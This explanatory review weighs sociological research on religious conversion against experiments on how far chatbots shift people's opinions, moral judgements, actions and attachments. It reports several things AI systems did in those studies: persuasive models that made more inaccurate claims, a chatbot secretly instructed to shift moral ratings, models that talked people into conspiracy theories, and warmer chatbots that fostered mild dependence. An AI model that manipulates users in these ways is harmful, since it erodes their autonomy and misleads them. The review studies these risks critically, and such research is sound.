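# Can conversational AI convert people to a new moral or ideological worldview?

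## What conversion is and how researchers explain it

Conversion is a change of worldview that brings a new identity and a new way of life. The most familiar examples are religious, especially St Paul's, but people also convert to political movements and moral causes. Since the 1960s, sociologists have observed conversion up close, mostly in small religious groups, and have argued about which conditions it needs. Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that converse in ordinary language, and people can discuss their troubles, beliefs and plans with them at any hour. Whether a chatbot could convert someone depends first on what it takes for people to convert each other.

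The American sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965) gave a standard definition of conversion in *Becoming a World-Saver*. They assume that everyone has a more or less orderly picture of the world, and they define conversion as giving up one such picture for another. By this definition, a Catholic who becomes a Communist has converted, but a lapsed Catholic who starts going to Mass again has not, because the underlying picture never changed. Lofland and Stark complained that Christian writers used "conversion" for both events.

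By this standard, someone whose support for a carbon tax rises from four to six out of ten after some argument has changed an attitude but has not necessarily converted, since they may keep every other belief, friend and habit. The sociologist Richard Travisano described a change between these two, called alternation, in which a person varies an old outlook without replacing it. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, use his distinction to sort religious groups and suggest that most people who join the Mormons undergo alternation. They say this classification gave them more trouble than any other, because the difference is one of degree and few researchers had measured it.

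Radicalisation is the process of adopting extremist ideas, whether or not it leads to violence. It only partly overlaps with conversion, because a nationalist can become an extreme nationalist without changing worldview, and many people convert to worldviews that are not extreme.

In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed false belief that evidence does not shift and that the person's own community does not share. Converts adopt a view that other people already hold, but a person can experience both delusion and conversion. The missionary who brought the group Lofland and Stark studied to America had heard voices since her teens, long before she converted. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, unable to decide which explanation of his troubles to accept. Chatbots make delusion and conversion harder to tell apart,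 because a belief that someone develops in private with a program may not be shared by any community.

Joining a group is also different from converting. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's entry *Conversion* uses "recruitment" for taking part and "conversion" for belief and feeling. People can take part without converting. Greil and Rudy cite the sociologist Balch, who covertly observed a UFO cult for seven weeks in 1975 and found that active members continued to doubt what their leaders taught.

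### The Lofland-Stark model

Lofland and Stark based their account on a small group they called the D.P., after its doctrine, the "Divine Precepts". The group was an early American branch of the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea. A missionary they called Miss Lee arrived in a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959, won five committed converts there, and moved with them to a large city on the West Coast. Members expected God to restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. They typically lived together, pooled their wages and spent their spare time recruiting.

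The fieldwork ran from early 1962 to mid-1963, with lighter observation for another year. Lofland and Stark took part in the group's life and interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown some interest but not converted. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had full information on 15. From these cases they drew seven conditions, which they pictured as a funnel because each one reduces the number of people who might convert. They held that every condition was necessary and that all seven together seemed to be enough. The conditions usually build up in the order below, but not always.

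The funnel starts with tension, a gap between life as it is and life as it ought to be that a person feels acutely and for a long time. Its sources varied. One early convert, Merwin, had put money into a boarding house that the city then condemned. His workmate Elmer thought of himself as a scholar and inventor but had twice failed at college. Lofland and Stark concede that many people have worse problems. They claim only that converts felt their problems more acutely, and for longer, than most people do.

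The person must also see problems in religious terms. People in trouble can blame their own psychology, society or the supernatural, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. Several people who met other conditions of the model never converted because they had already settled on a psychiatric explanation. The converts knew surprisingly little about psychiatry or politics, and they kept interpreting events religiously even after giving up on the churches.

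This leads to seekership, in which people come to think of themselves as searching for a religious system that will make sense of their discontent, and act accordingly. One man went to Religious Science in the morning and to a fundamentalist service in the evening. The seekers shared two loose assumptions, that spirits intervene in the material world and that everything exists for a purpose. Lofland and Stark thought this was enough agreement with the doctrine. Much of the new worldview was still new to the converts, since most had expected some vague and gradual New Age and came to believe in an imminent end of the world only when they converted.

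Tension, a religious outlook and seekership are all present before the person meets the group. The next condition is that the meeting must come at a turning point, when old plans have ended or failed and the person has to do something different. Converts had recently moved house, lost a business, left school or failed an examination. Their old obligations had weakened, so they could take on new ones.

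The next step is an affective bond, a positive emotional tie to at least one believer. Lofland and Stark found that this tie came before the belief, and they describe final conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Miss Lee recalled that at first she "could not agree with the message intellectually", yet she lived in the founder's house because she enjoyed his company, and eventually decided that the message was true. Lester, a graduate student and the most intellectual of the converts, spent weeks trying to reconcile the doctrine with his reason after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee. Conversion also spread through existing friendships. Bertha met Miss Lee first, followed by her neighbours Minnie Mae and Alice, then Alice's husband Merwin, then Merwin's friend Elmer.

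For someone to convert, ties outside the group have to be weak, distant or inactive. Most converts had nobody close enough to notice what was happening, and some kept it quiet. A German immigrant strongly attached to his mother wrote to her about the group only months after he had made up his mind. When someone close was present and knew, the outcome was uncertain. One newly married student had come to believe much of the doctrine, but his wife could not follow him, so he left. He burst into a prayer meeting in tears to announce it, although he still thought the message was probably true. His belief took months more to fade.

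According to Lofland and Stark, these six conditions produce a verbal convert, someone who sincerely professes the new belief but does little for it. Four of the people they studied stayed at that stage. A total convert acts on the belief by giving time, money or loyalty. Becoming one requires intensive interaction, which means daily and even hourly contact with people who are already committed.

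Such contact has this effect because it changes how people interpret everyday life. The D.P. doctrine attributed even the smallest events to a war between good and evil spirits, with the convert at its centre. Someone who heard events explained this way many times a day began to explain them the same way unprompted. Because every explanation pointed to the approaching end, doing nothing came to seem indefensible. Committed members were also there whenever a newcomer wavered. People who agreed with the doctrine but lived apart from the group did not take an active part.

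Two episodes support this. Miss Lee's first five converts agreed with her verbally for many months but committed themselves only after she moved into Merwin and Alice's house, a few dozen yards from Bertha and Minnie Mae. For about 11 months, the immigrant's older sister resisted pressure to give up her own flat. Within two months of moving in with the group, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

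Lofland and Stark had studied one obscure group, and they left open whether their model would fit moves between widely held worldviews. They also doubted that the D.P. had any special appeal for the people it converted. They thought its advantage over rival groups was that its members were present, made friends and stayed in touch. If they are right, the spread of a worldview depends less on its content than on steady access to people at the right moment.

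### How the model fared in other groups

The most thorough test was Snow and Phillips's (1980) *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, a study of the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose members chant a set phrase to a sacred scroll and try to bring others to do the same. Snow took part in the movement for 18 months as a nominal convert. He and Phillips also interviewed 15 core members and coded 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, six for each month from 1966 to 1974 except two years they could not obtain. For several of the conditions, only 330 testimonies had enough information.

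Greil and Rudy studied more groups in less depth. They gathered every case study they could find that reported on all seven conditions. The ten studies, including the original, covered groups ranging from Hare Krishna to the Mormons. For each study, they recorded whether the published evidence fitted the model.

| Condition | Snow and Phillips: converts to Nichiren Shoshu | Greil and Rudy: groups with a clear "yes", out of ten |
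|---|---|---|
| Tension | 69% recalled "spiritual" problems | 7 |
| Religious outlook | 22% | 6 |
| Seekership | 22% at most | 6 |
| Turning point | 72% mentioned a possible one | 5 |
| Affective bond | 82% came in through a friend or relative | 8 |
| Weak outside ties | Outside ties often helped | 6 |
| Intensive interaction | Essential, from observation | 9 |

The 69 per cent figure for tension is much weaker evidence that tension contributes to conversion than it appears, because Snow and Phillips had no comparison group. Their converts recalled about three problems each from the time before they joined, with meaninglessness and lack of direction among the most common, but surveys of the general public also found high rates of problems. In 1957 University of Michigan researchers found that roughly 41 per cent of American adults reported marital problems and 75 per cent had trouble raising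 their children. When the sociologist Max Heirich compared Catholic Pentecostals with a matched sample of other people, both groups reported plenty of stress. Greil and Rudy knew of one study that had measured distress while conversion was under way, Galanter's at a Unification Church workshop. It gave the idea some support, finding lower well-being among the guests than in a matched population.

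A more serious problem with the testimonies, according to Snow and Phillips, is that converts reinterpret their past in light of their new belief. One young man recalled that before he joined he had "thought I was pretty cool", and that chanting had shown him he was "a total loser". Others said they had been unaware of any problems until they joined. In such cases, the conversion itself may have produced the unhappiness. The newspaper also printed testimonies partly to attract recruits, and stories of misery followed by rescue suit that purpose. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, adds that accounts of conversion tend to grow more selective over time.

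Turning points have the same weakness. In Snow and Phillips's study, 72 per cent of converts mentioned a lost job, a divorce or a similar event. Adding those who called themselves hippies or wanderers raises the share to about 93 per cent, and a condition that nearly everyone meets explains little. Converts seldom called such events turning points, and reserved the term for a moment well into their membership. One nurse, for example, had been chanting for some time when a convention in San Diego gave her what she called real faith. Greil and Rudy sensibly suggest trusting converts more about events than about feelings, because others can check whether someone met the group soon after moving to San Francisco, but not whether it was a time of great inner tension.

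The two papers differ over how much a person's earlier outlook matters. Most of the converts Snow and Phillips studied had not previously seen life in religious terms. Some had turned to politics, and more had turned to drugs, alcohol, diet or exercise. Greil and Rudy reply that Snow and Phillips's measures made it hard to detect a prior leaning towards the movement. But they also weaken their own evidence for such leanings by observing that people naturally join movements whose ideas make sense to them, and that anyone who looks hard enough can find some overlap between two worldviews.

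The disagreement about outside ties is more instructive. In Nichiren Shoshu, most recruits arrived through friends and relatives, and the movement told members to look after their other relationships, since every acquaintance was a possible recruit. Members also learned to blame themselves for their quarrels, which sometimes repaired the relationships. A pattern Greil and Rudy found across ten groups explains why the D.P. differed. Groups that the public looked down on, and that asked members to leave jobs and families, tended to win converts whose outside ties were weak or broken. Respectable groups that left daily life intact did not need converts with weak ties. On this reading, outside ties hinder conversion when the people around a convert would object to it.

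Of the remaining factors, Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion of any kind is highly improbable without an affective bond and intensive interaction. Thirteen of the 15 most active members in Snow's local cell had joined through a spouse, relative, friend or acquaintance, and people recruited on the street seemed to convert only after forming a tie with a member. The movement then deliberately kept in close contact with newcomers. It held meetings four evenings a week, and the recruiter, as "Junior Group Leader", answered the newcomer's questions, visited them at home to correct their chanting and took them along to recruit strangers. Snow himself received phone calls at all hours.

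Greil and Rudy agreed, though their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. Two of the ten groups, the Mormons and the UFO cult, showed no sign that bonds mattered. Greil and Rudy doubted that the Mormon recruits had converted at all, and the UFO cult's rules discouraged close ties. They also write that intensive interaction was important in all ten groups, but their table has no evidence of this for the Mormons, and the UFO cult did not encourage much contact between members. They counted the UFO cult because it demanded total commitment to its goals, which is different from daily conversation with believers. If an absorbing activity can meet the condition without much contact, the condition is broader than the term "intensive interaction" suggests.

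Lofland came to think that the model made converts too passive, and by 1978 he was urging researchers to study "how people go about converting themselves". Snow and Phillips accepted that most converts were interested from the start, but argued that interest does not explain why one outlook among dozens becomes central to a person's life. They also argued that people cannot talk themselves into a worldview until someone has introduced them to its language.

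### How many people convert

Studies of converts leave out everyone who heard the same message and did not convert. The British sociologist Eileen Barker set out to count these people, partly to test the popular charge that the Unification Church brainwashed its recruits. She followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. At these workshops, as she describes in *In God's Name*, guests had little chance to talk to one another without a member present. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90 per cent did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of her book on the research, reports that 10 per cent joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later.

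Other retellings give different figures. According to Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than 25 per cent stayed for more than a week and 5 per cent remained after one year. Barker's own statement and Sexton's figures are consistent with each other, so the best reading is that one guest in ten joined and one in twenty-five remained. These rates are for guests who had already given up a weekend to the church. Of everyone who visited one of its centres at least once, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement two years later, according to the same Wikipedia article.

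Outsiders overestimated the church's success because they saw its members but not the people who had left. In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) notes that people counted converts more readily than defectors, and doubts that Western membership ever exceeded a few thousand in the late 1970s and 1980s. Four per cent is still a high rate for a weekend workshop when the outcome is full-time service to an unpopular movement. A workshop can hold only so many guests, but a chatbot has no such limit, so a far lower rate across a very large number of users could produce more converts than the church ever had.

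Barker also compared joiners with guests who did not join and with people of similar age and background who had no contact with the church. The joiners were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and many were looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. She did not find them weak or unusually suggestible. Sexton reports that when Barker asked people what their ideal in life had been when the church approached them, the answer that most distinguished members was that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. This comparison makes her findings better evidence for seekership than testimonies alone, although the members were still describing their earlier ideals after they had joined.

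In a footnote to *In God's Name*, Barker reports meeting a few members who had joined after reading the movement's scripture by themselves, without ever attending a workshop. She does not record whether they had friends in the church by then or how committed they became, so these cases do not refute the importance of personal bonds. They do suggest that reading can sometimes bring a person a long way toward conversion before they meet a believer.

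### Gaps in the evidence

These findings come from small, unusual groups. Researchers studied nearly all of them between the 1960s and the early 1980s, mainly in the United States, and many of the converts were young adults with few obligations. Greil and Rudy do not claim that their ten cases represent new religious movements in general, let alone political or moral conversion. Each research team also defined the conditions differently, and Greil and Rudy often had to rely on an author's statement that a condition was present.

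Few studies of conversion have comparison groups. Heirich, Galanter and Barker had them, but Lofland and Stark did not, and neither did Snow and Phillips. Without data on people who met the same group and did not convert, a researcher can describe what converts have in common but cannot say what caused them to convert. This problem weakens the evidence for bonds and intensive interaction as much as the evidence for tension. Someone who already half believes will make friends in the movement and attend often, so some of the contact may result from the change it is supposed to explain. Lofland and Stark observed that converts formed attachments while they still had doubts, which is evidence against that explanation, but the observation rests on a handful of people.

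Most studies also analyze whole groups and assume that every member went through the same change. But in one of the ten groups, a Christian household called Crusade House, only about half the residents reported a drastic change in how they lived. Nearly all the evidence about life before conversion comes from converts looking back. Saved chatbot conversations would be better on this one point, since they preserve what a person wrote before and after the change.

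In all of these studies, the bond was with a person who held the faith, could be hurt by a refusal and had a community to offer, so nobody had reason to ask which of those features led to conversion.

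## How far AI conversations change beliefs and moral judgements

Argument is the easiest part of a conversion to test by itself. Researchers can pay a stranger to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes and ask what that person believes before and after. In the Lofland-Stark account, argument did little on its own, even for an intellectual like Lester. A chatbot in an experiment offers no household to join or friends to meet, and participants usually talk to it only once, so any change it produces comes mostly from argument.

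### Political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, published in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. It involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 large language models, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in conversations across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for it. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

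On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's position than the control group moved. Among people who initially disagreed, the difference was 15.2 points, enough to move a firm opponent from 20 to a milder 35. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved people 3.6 points further in conversation than with a 200-word written message, or about 50% more.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved people 8.3 points, and when told to supply facts and evidence, they moved people 10.6. Two gentler strategies did worse than the plain instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's views and listens before arguing, and moral reframing, which presents a position as an expression of the listener's own values. Tailoring the argument to what the researchers knew about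 a person added less than half a point. These results seem to conflict with the studies of conversion, in which warmth and attention came first, but the conversations lasted nine minutes, which is very little time for listening to have an effect.

The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded people. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion between the experiment's conditions. But accuracy fell. When one version of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people 15.9 points, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims they produced were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.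 The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use invented information, its claims became less accurate and no more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

Small models can also persuade people on this scale. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small, publicly downloadable model with a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. The small model's effect rose from about six points to nine, level with an older version of GPT-4o.

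Chatbots in ordinary use are seldom instructed to persuade anyone, but they can still shift opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with voice conversations in which the size and direction of the shift varied with the model's stance. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 AI conversations with earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue with one another. The polls had narrowed the spread of opinion and the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while the AI conversations slightly widened the spread and left the party gap about the same. The comparison is loose because different people took part at different times, but it fits the worry that people who work out their views in private with a chatbot may end up with views that nobody else holds.

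### A contest with skilled persuaders

Ten minutes of argument from anyone might produce shifts of this size. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments and 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The first three experiments used ten British policy questions and the same 100-point scale. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, with up to £1,000 for the best of the skilled groups.

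| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
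| Professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved people by roughly 13 points. None of the 275 individual humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Crossing the midpoint on one policy question is only a change of attitude, though Hackenburg and colleagues call this converting opponents.

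The AI's advantage came from volume. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. They felt less understood too, but that drop was only about half as large. At any speed, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had made things up.

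The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers compared Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers, hired from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

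### How quickly the effects fade

In the *Science* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also resurveyed participants in the first three experiments of the contest with skilled persuaders, and 2,782 replied, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and another chance to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these later donations.

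The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to reply as people who had talked to a human, so differences in who replied probably do not explain the results. Most of the AI's effect had disappeared by the follow-up, but the share that remained was at least as large as it was for the humans, so the AI's influence was no more superficial than theirs.

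Beliefs that arise from friendship can fade too, as the newly married student's did after he left the D.P. Members of Nichiren Shoshu kept reinforcing newcomers' beliefs, so their case doesn't show whether those beliefs would have lasted without reinforcement. A single conversation with a chatbot resembles an encounter with a street recruiter, which in Snow and Phillips's study seldom led to conversion unless a friendship followed.

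### Conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that aimed to lead people away from false beliefs and had a longer-lasting effect. American participants each named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained in their own words what had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the most advanced models at the time, then argued against that theory for three rounds, responding to the evidence the person had given. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

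On a 100-point scale, belief in the chosen theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 12.3 points more when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. In the first study, more than a quarter of those who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. Costello and colleagues contacted these people again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief.

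This is a benefit, and here the AI persuaded people without becoming less accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled AI claims as true and the other as misleading. In the roughly 1 per cent of cases where the theory someone named was true, the AI did not significantly reduce their belief in it.

It is unclear why these changes lasted when changes in political opinion did not. Possibly it is because participants chose the belief and heard answers to their own reasons for it, whereas people in the political experiments discussed an issue the researchers had assigned. People who follow politics also soon hear the other side of a policy debate, but someone who learns that a piece of evidence is wrong may never encounter a reason to change back. However, the experiments also differed in the models used, the countries studied and the length of follow-up (two months versus ten).

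The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. General belief across a list of 15 theories fell by about 3 points, and much of that drop remained two months later. This is some evidence that changing one belief can weaken related ones. But belief in the discussed theory fell less among people for whom it mattered more to how they understood the world, and for whom a change would have been closer to a conversion. Among those who rated their theory most important, belief fell by 5.8 points, less than half the average in either study, with a margin of error that nearly included zero.

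Costello and colleagues warned that models without safeguards might also talk people into false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later experiments by Costello's group in which models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

### Moral judgements

Conspiracy theories are claims about facts, and opinions on policy depend partly on facts. Moral judgements seem closer to the core of a worldview. Based on a small study of 53 people, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that five minutes with a chatbot can shift moral judgements for at least two weeks.

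The participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, read eight short scenarios of moderate wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They rated each one from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and had hidden instructions to shift the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four, a control chatbot talked about neutral subjects. Two weeks later, 47 people rated all eight scenarios again. The averages below come from the 26 of them who had given at least one low rating that the chatbot then tried to raise.

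| Scenarios | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low first rating, chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| High first rating, chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Both sets of ratings moved the way the chatbot pushed, while the control ratings barely moved. But both sets would probably have drifted in those directions without any persuasion. A rating reflects partly a settled view and partly chance, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading. If researchers pick out unusually low ratings and ask again, chance will tend to be less extreme the second time, so the average will rise. Unusually high ratings will fall for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Because the chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, regression would move them in the same directions as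 persuasion. The steady control average does not rule this out, because the control scenarios include both high and low first ratings, and their drifts cancel out.

Teng and colleagues' overall "persuasion index" has the same flaw. For the scenarios the chatbot discussed, any change in the direction it argued for counts as positive, whether the rating rose or fell. For the control scenarios, rises count as positive and falls as negative, so they offset each other. Regression to the mean alone could therefore produce a gap between the discussed and control scenarios.

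Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and, in their supplement, split the control scenarios into those people had first rated above 5 and those rated below it. In the few minutes between the first two ratings, neither group of controls changed significantly, while the ratings of the discussed scenarios did. This is reasonable evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect, but weaker evidence of persuasion, because the control chatbot never mentioned the scenario. People might moderate their first reaction after thinking about a case for five minutes, even without hearing an argument for one side.

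The check does not work for the two-week claim. It should compare the change from the first rating to the last with the change in controls that started equally high or low. Teng and colleagues instead start from the rating right after the conversation. Over the following two weeks, ratings of the controls that had started above 5 fell significantly, which they attribute to regression, while ratings of the discussed scenarios held steady. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed, although Teng and colleagues take the result as a sign that the persuasion lasted. The paper does not report whether any gap remained.

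The effect sizes are also unreliable. Cohen's *d* divides a change by the typical spread of the ratings, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. For the shift to stricter judgements at two weeks, the abstract gives 2.069 and the main text gives 2.269, but dividing the change of 1.48 points by the average spread of the two sets of ratings gives only about 0.95. For the persuasion index right after the conversation, the paper reports a *d* of 0.181, but its test statistic implies about 0.49 by the usual formula for paired ratings. Teng and colleagues also write that the effect grew over the two weeks, although their test found no significant difference between the ratings right after the conversation and those two weeks later.

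A new study would settle most of this if its chatbot tried to push some high ratings higher and some low ratings lower, against the drift, and its control chatbot discussed the scenario without taking a side.

Even taken at face value, the changes were limited. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people judged the act less wrong but did not significantly reduce the punishment they thought it deserved. Someone who had adopted a new moral outlook would presumably change both judgements.

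### Repeated conversations

Regular conversations might renew a fading effect or build on it. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes data that could help to answer this. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each held four weekly conversations with one model about one subject: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion and how convinced they remained of their initial arguments. They also split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

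Carrillo and colleagues published the conversations and ratings but do not report whether opinions changed. Other researchers can analyse the data, but the study's design limits what they can learn. It had no control group, and participants did not rate their opinions before the first conversation. The researchers instructed the models to point out fallacies in what people wrote, but gave them no position to argue for. The 770 participants were also unusually persistent, since 2,644 people had registered.

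A sample record in the paper shows how hard self-reported change is to interpret. The participant gave the maximum score for remaining convinced of their initial arguments, but also reported that the conversation had changed their opinion by 50 points out of 100. They answered the final question, which was about their own thoughts on climate change, with a bulleted summary of its causes that reads as if a chatbot wrote it.

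### Conduct, identity and relationships

A few experiments have begun to measure actions as well as opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had an AI ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Signing required giving a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and by 19.7 in another.

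The results do not support the idea that people signed because the AI had changed their minds. The models and strategies that changed attitudes most were no better at producing signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective way to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A convert has to adopt a belief and then act on it, but in this experiment the two changes happened mostly in different people.

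Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus takes far less commitment than the D.P. asked of its members. The researchers also paid people to take part, which secured a degree of attention that a chatbot outside an experiment would have to attract without payment.

None of these experiments tracked whether participants later took on a new identity, changed their friends or began to explain everyday events in new terms. Costello and colleagues came closest to measuring relationships. After the conversation, participants said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their old theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. The researchers did not check whether they did so.

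Average ratings can also hide large changes in a few people, which matter most to the question of conversion. A shift of 1.9 points after ten months could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly, or that one person in fifty moved from one end of the scale to the other while nobody else moved. Barker's workshops kept about one guest in 25, so even a successful movement has very little effect on most of the people it meets. An experiment would need a large sample, and measures of how people live as well as what they think, to detect so small a minority.

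## Personal bonds and the loss of outside ties

In the Lofland-Stark model, a person bonds with a believer before adopting the belief. The bond is most likely to lead to conversion when few people outside the group are close enough to the person to object. The newly married student, for example, had a wife who could object. A chatbot could contribute to conversion by forming a bond with a person, weakening the person's other ties, or both.

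### Who joined after the Unification Church's workshops

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter measured guests' well-being at Unification Church workshops and recorded which of them joined. His paper *Psychological Induction into the Large Group* (1980) covers about a hundred guests at 21-day workshops. After two days, 71 per cent had left. Eventually 9 per cent joined, close to the one in ten that Barker found in London.

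Galanter found that guests who joined the church had weaker ties to people outside it than guests who stayed well beyond the first two days and then went home. These late leavers are the best comparison for the joiners because they had also heard the teachings at length and had liked the company enough to stay. He surveyed guests during the workshops, so the joiners were not recalling old friendships years later as committed members. But there were only nine or ten joiners, and people with weak ties may also have been unhappier or less settled. The result is consistent with outside ties keeping people from joining, but it does not establish that they did.

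The hosts' warmth cannot explain who joined, because every guest received it. Sexton's review in The Spectator describes hosts who never left a guest alone and gave them constant attention. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco her hosts gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". Barker was there to do research, but most of the other guests also went home without joining.

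Galanter also tried to explain why a bond changes what people believe. He found that the church members who felt closest to the group reported the greatest well-being. He argued that people arrive in distress, feel better as they grow close to the group, and are in effect rewarded for adopting its outlook, and that the distress returns if they pull away. On this account, a bond keeps people committed only if it makes them feel better for more than a moment.

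### Attachment to a chatbot

Researchers can test a chatbot's ability to form bonds more cleanly than a missionary's, because they can change the chatbot's manner while keeping everything else the same. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

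The five versions differed in the strength of a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. A language model represents text as lists of numbers, which determine the words it is likely to produce next. Kirk and colleagues assembled thousands of pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They trained a vector so that adding it to the model's internal numbers made the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. Adding half the vector had a milder effect, so the researchers could adjust warmth in smaller steps. A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can get a model to drop it. In tests, requests to change style barely affected the steered model.

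*Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, defines relationship-seeking as producing outputs that encourage users to treat a model as a social partner. In the trial, which the institute helped to run, the relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences, confided in the user and showed an investment in the relationship. The table compares people who used the two relationship-seeking versions with people who used the two relationship-avoiding ones.

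| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking versions' lead (points) |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | 7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | 5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Relying on the AI for advice and problems | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
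| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |

The warmer versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Participants' sadness at the end of each week rose by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warmer ones. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. They also felt less understood as the month went on. Kirk and colleagues compare this to mild forms of dependence, in which people increasingly want something while enjoying it less.

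About 23 per cent of participants showed that pattern. The main analysis counted anyone whose liking trended down and whose sadness trended up, however slightly, so this is not a diagnosis. Emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version, the combination closest to real companionship, produced about one extra case for every 11 people compared with political conversations with a relationship-avoiding version.

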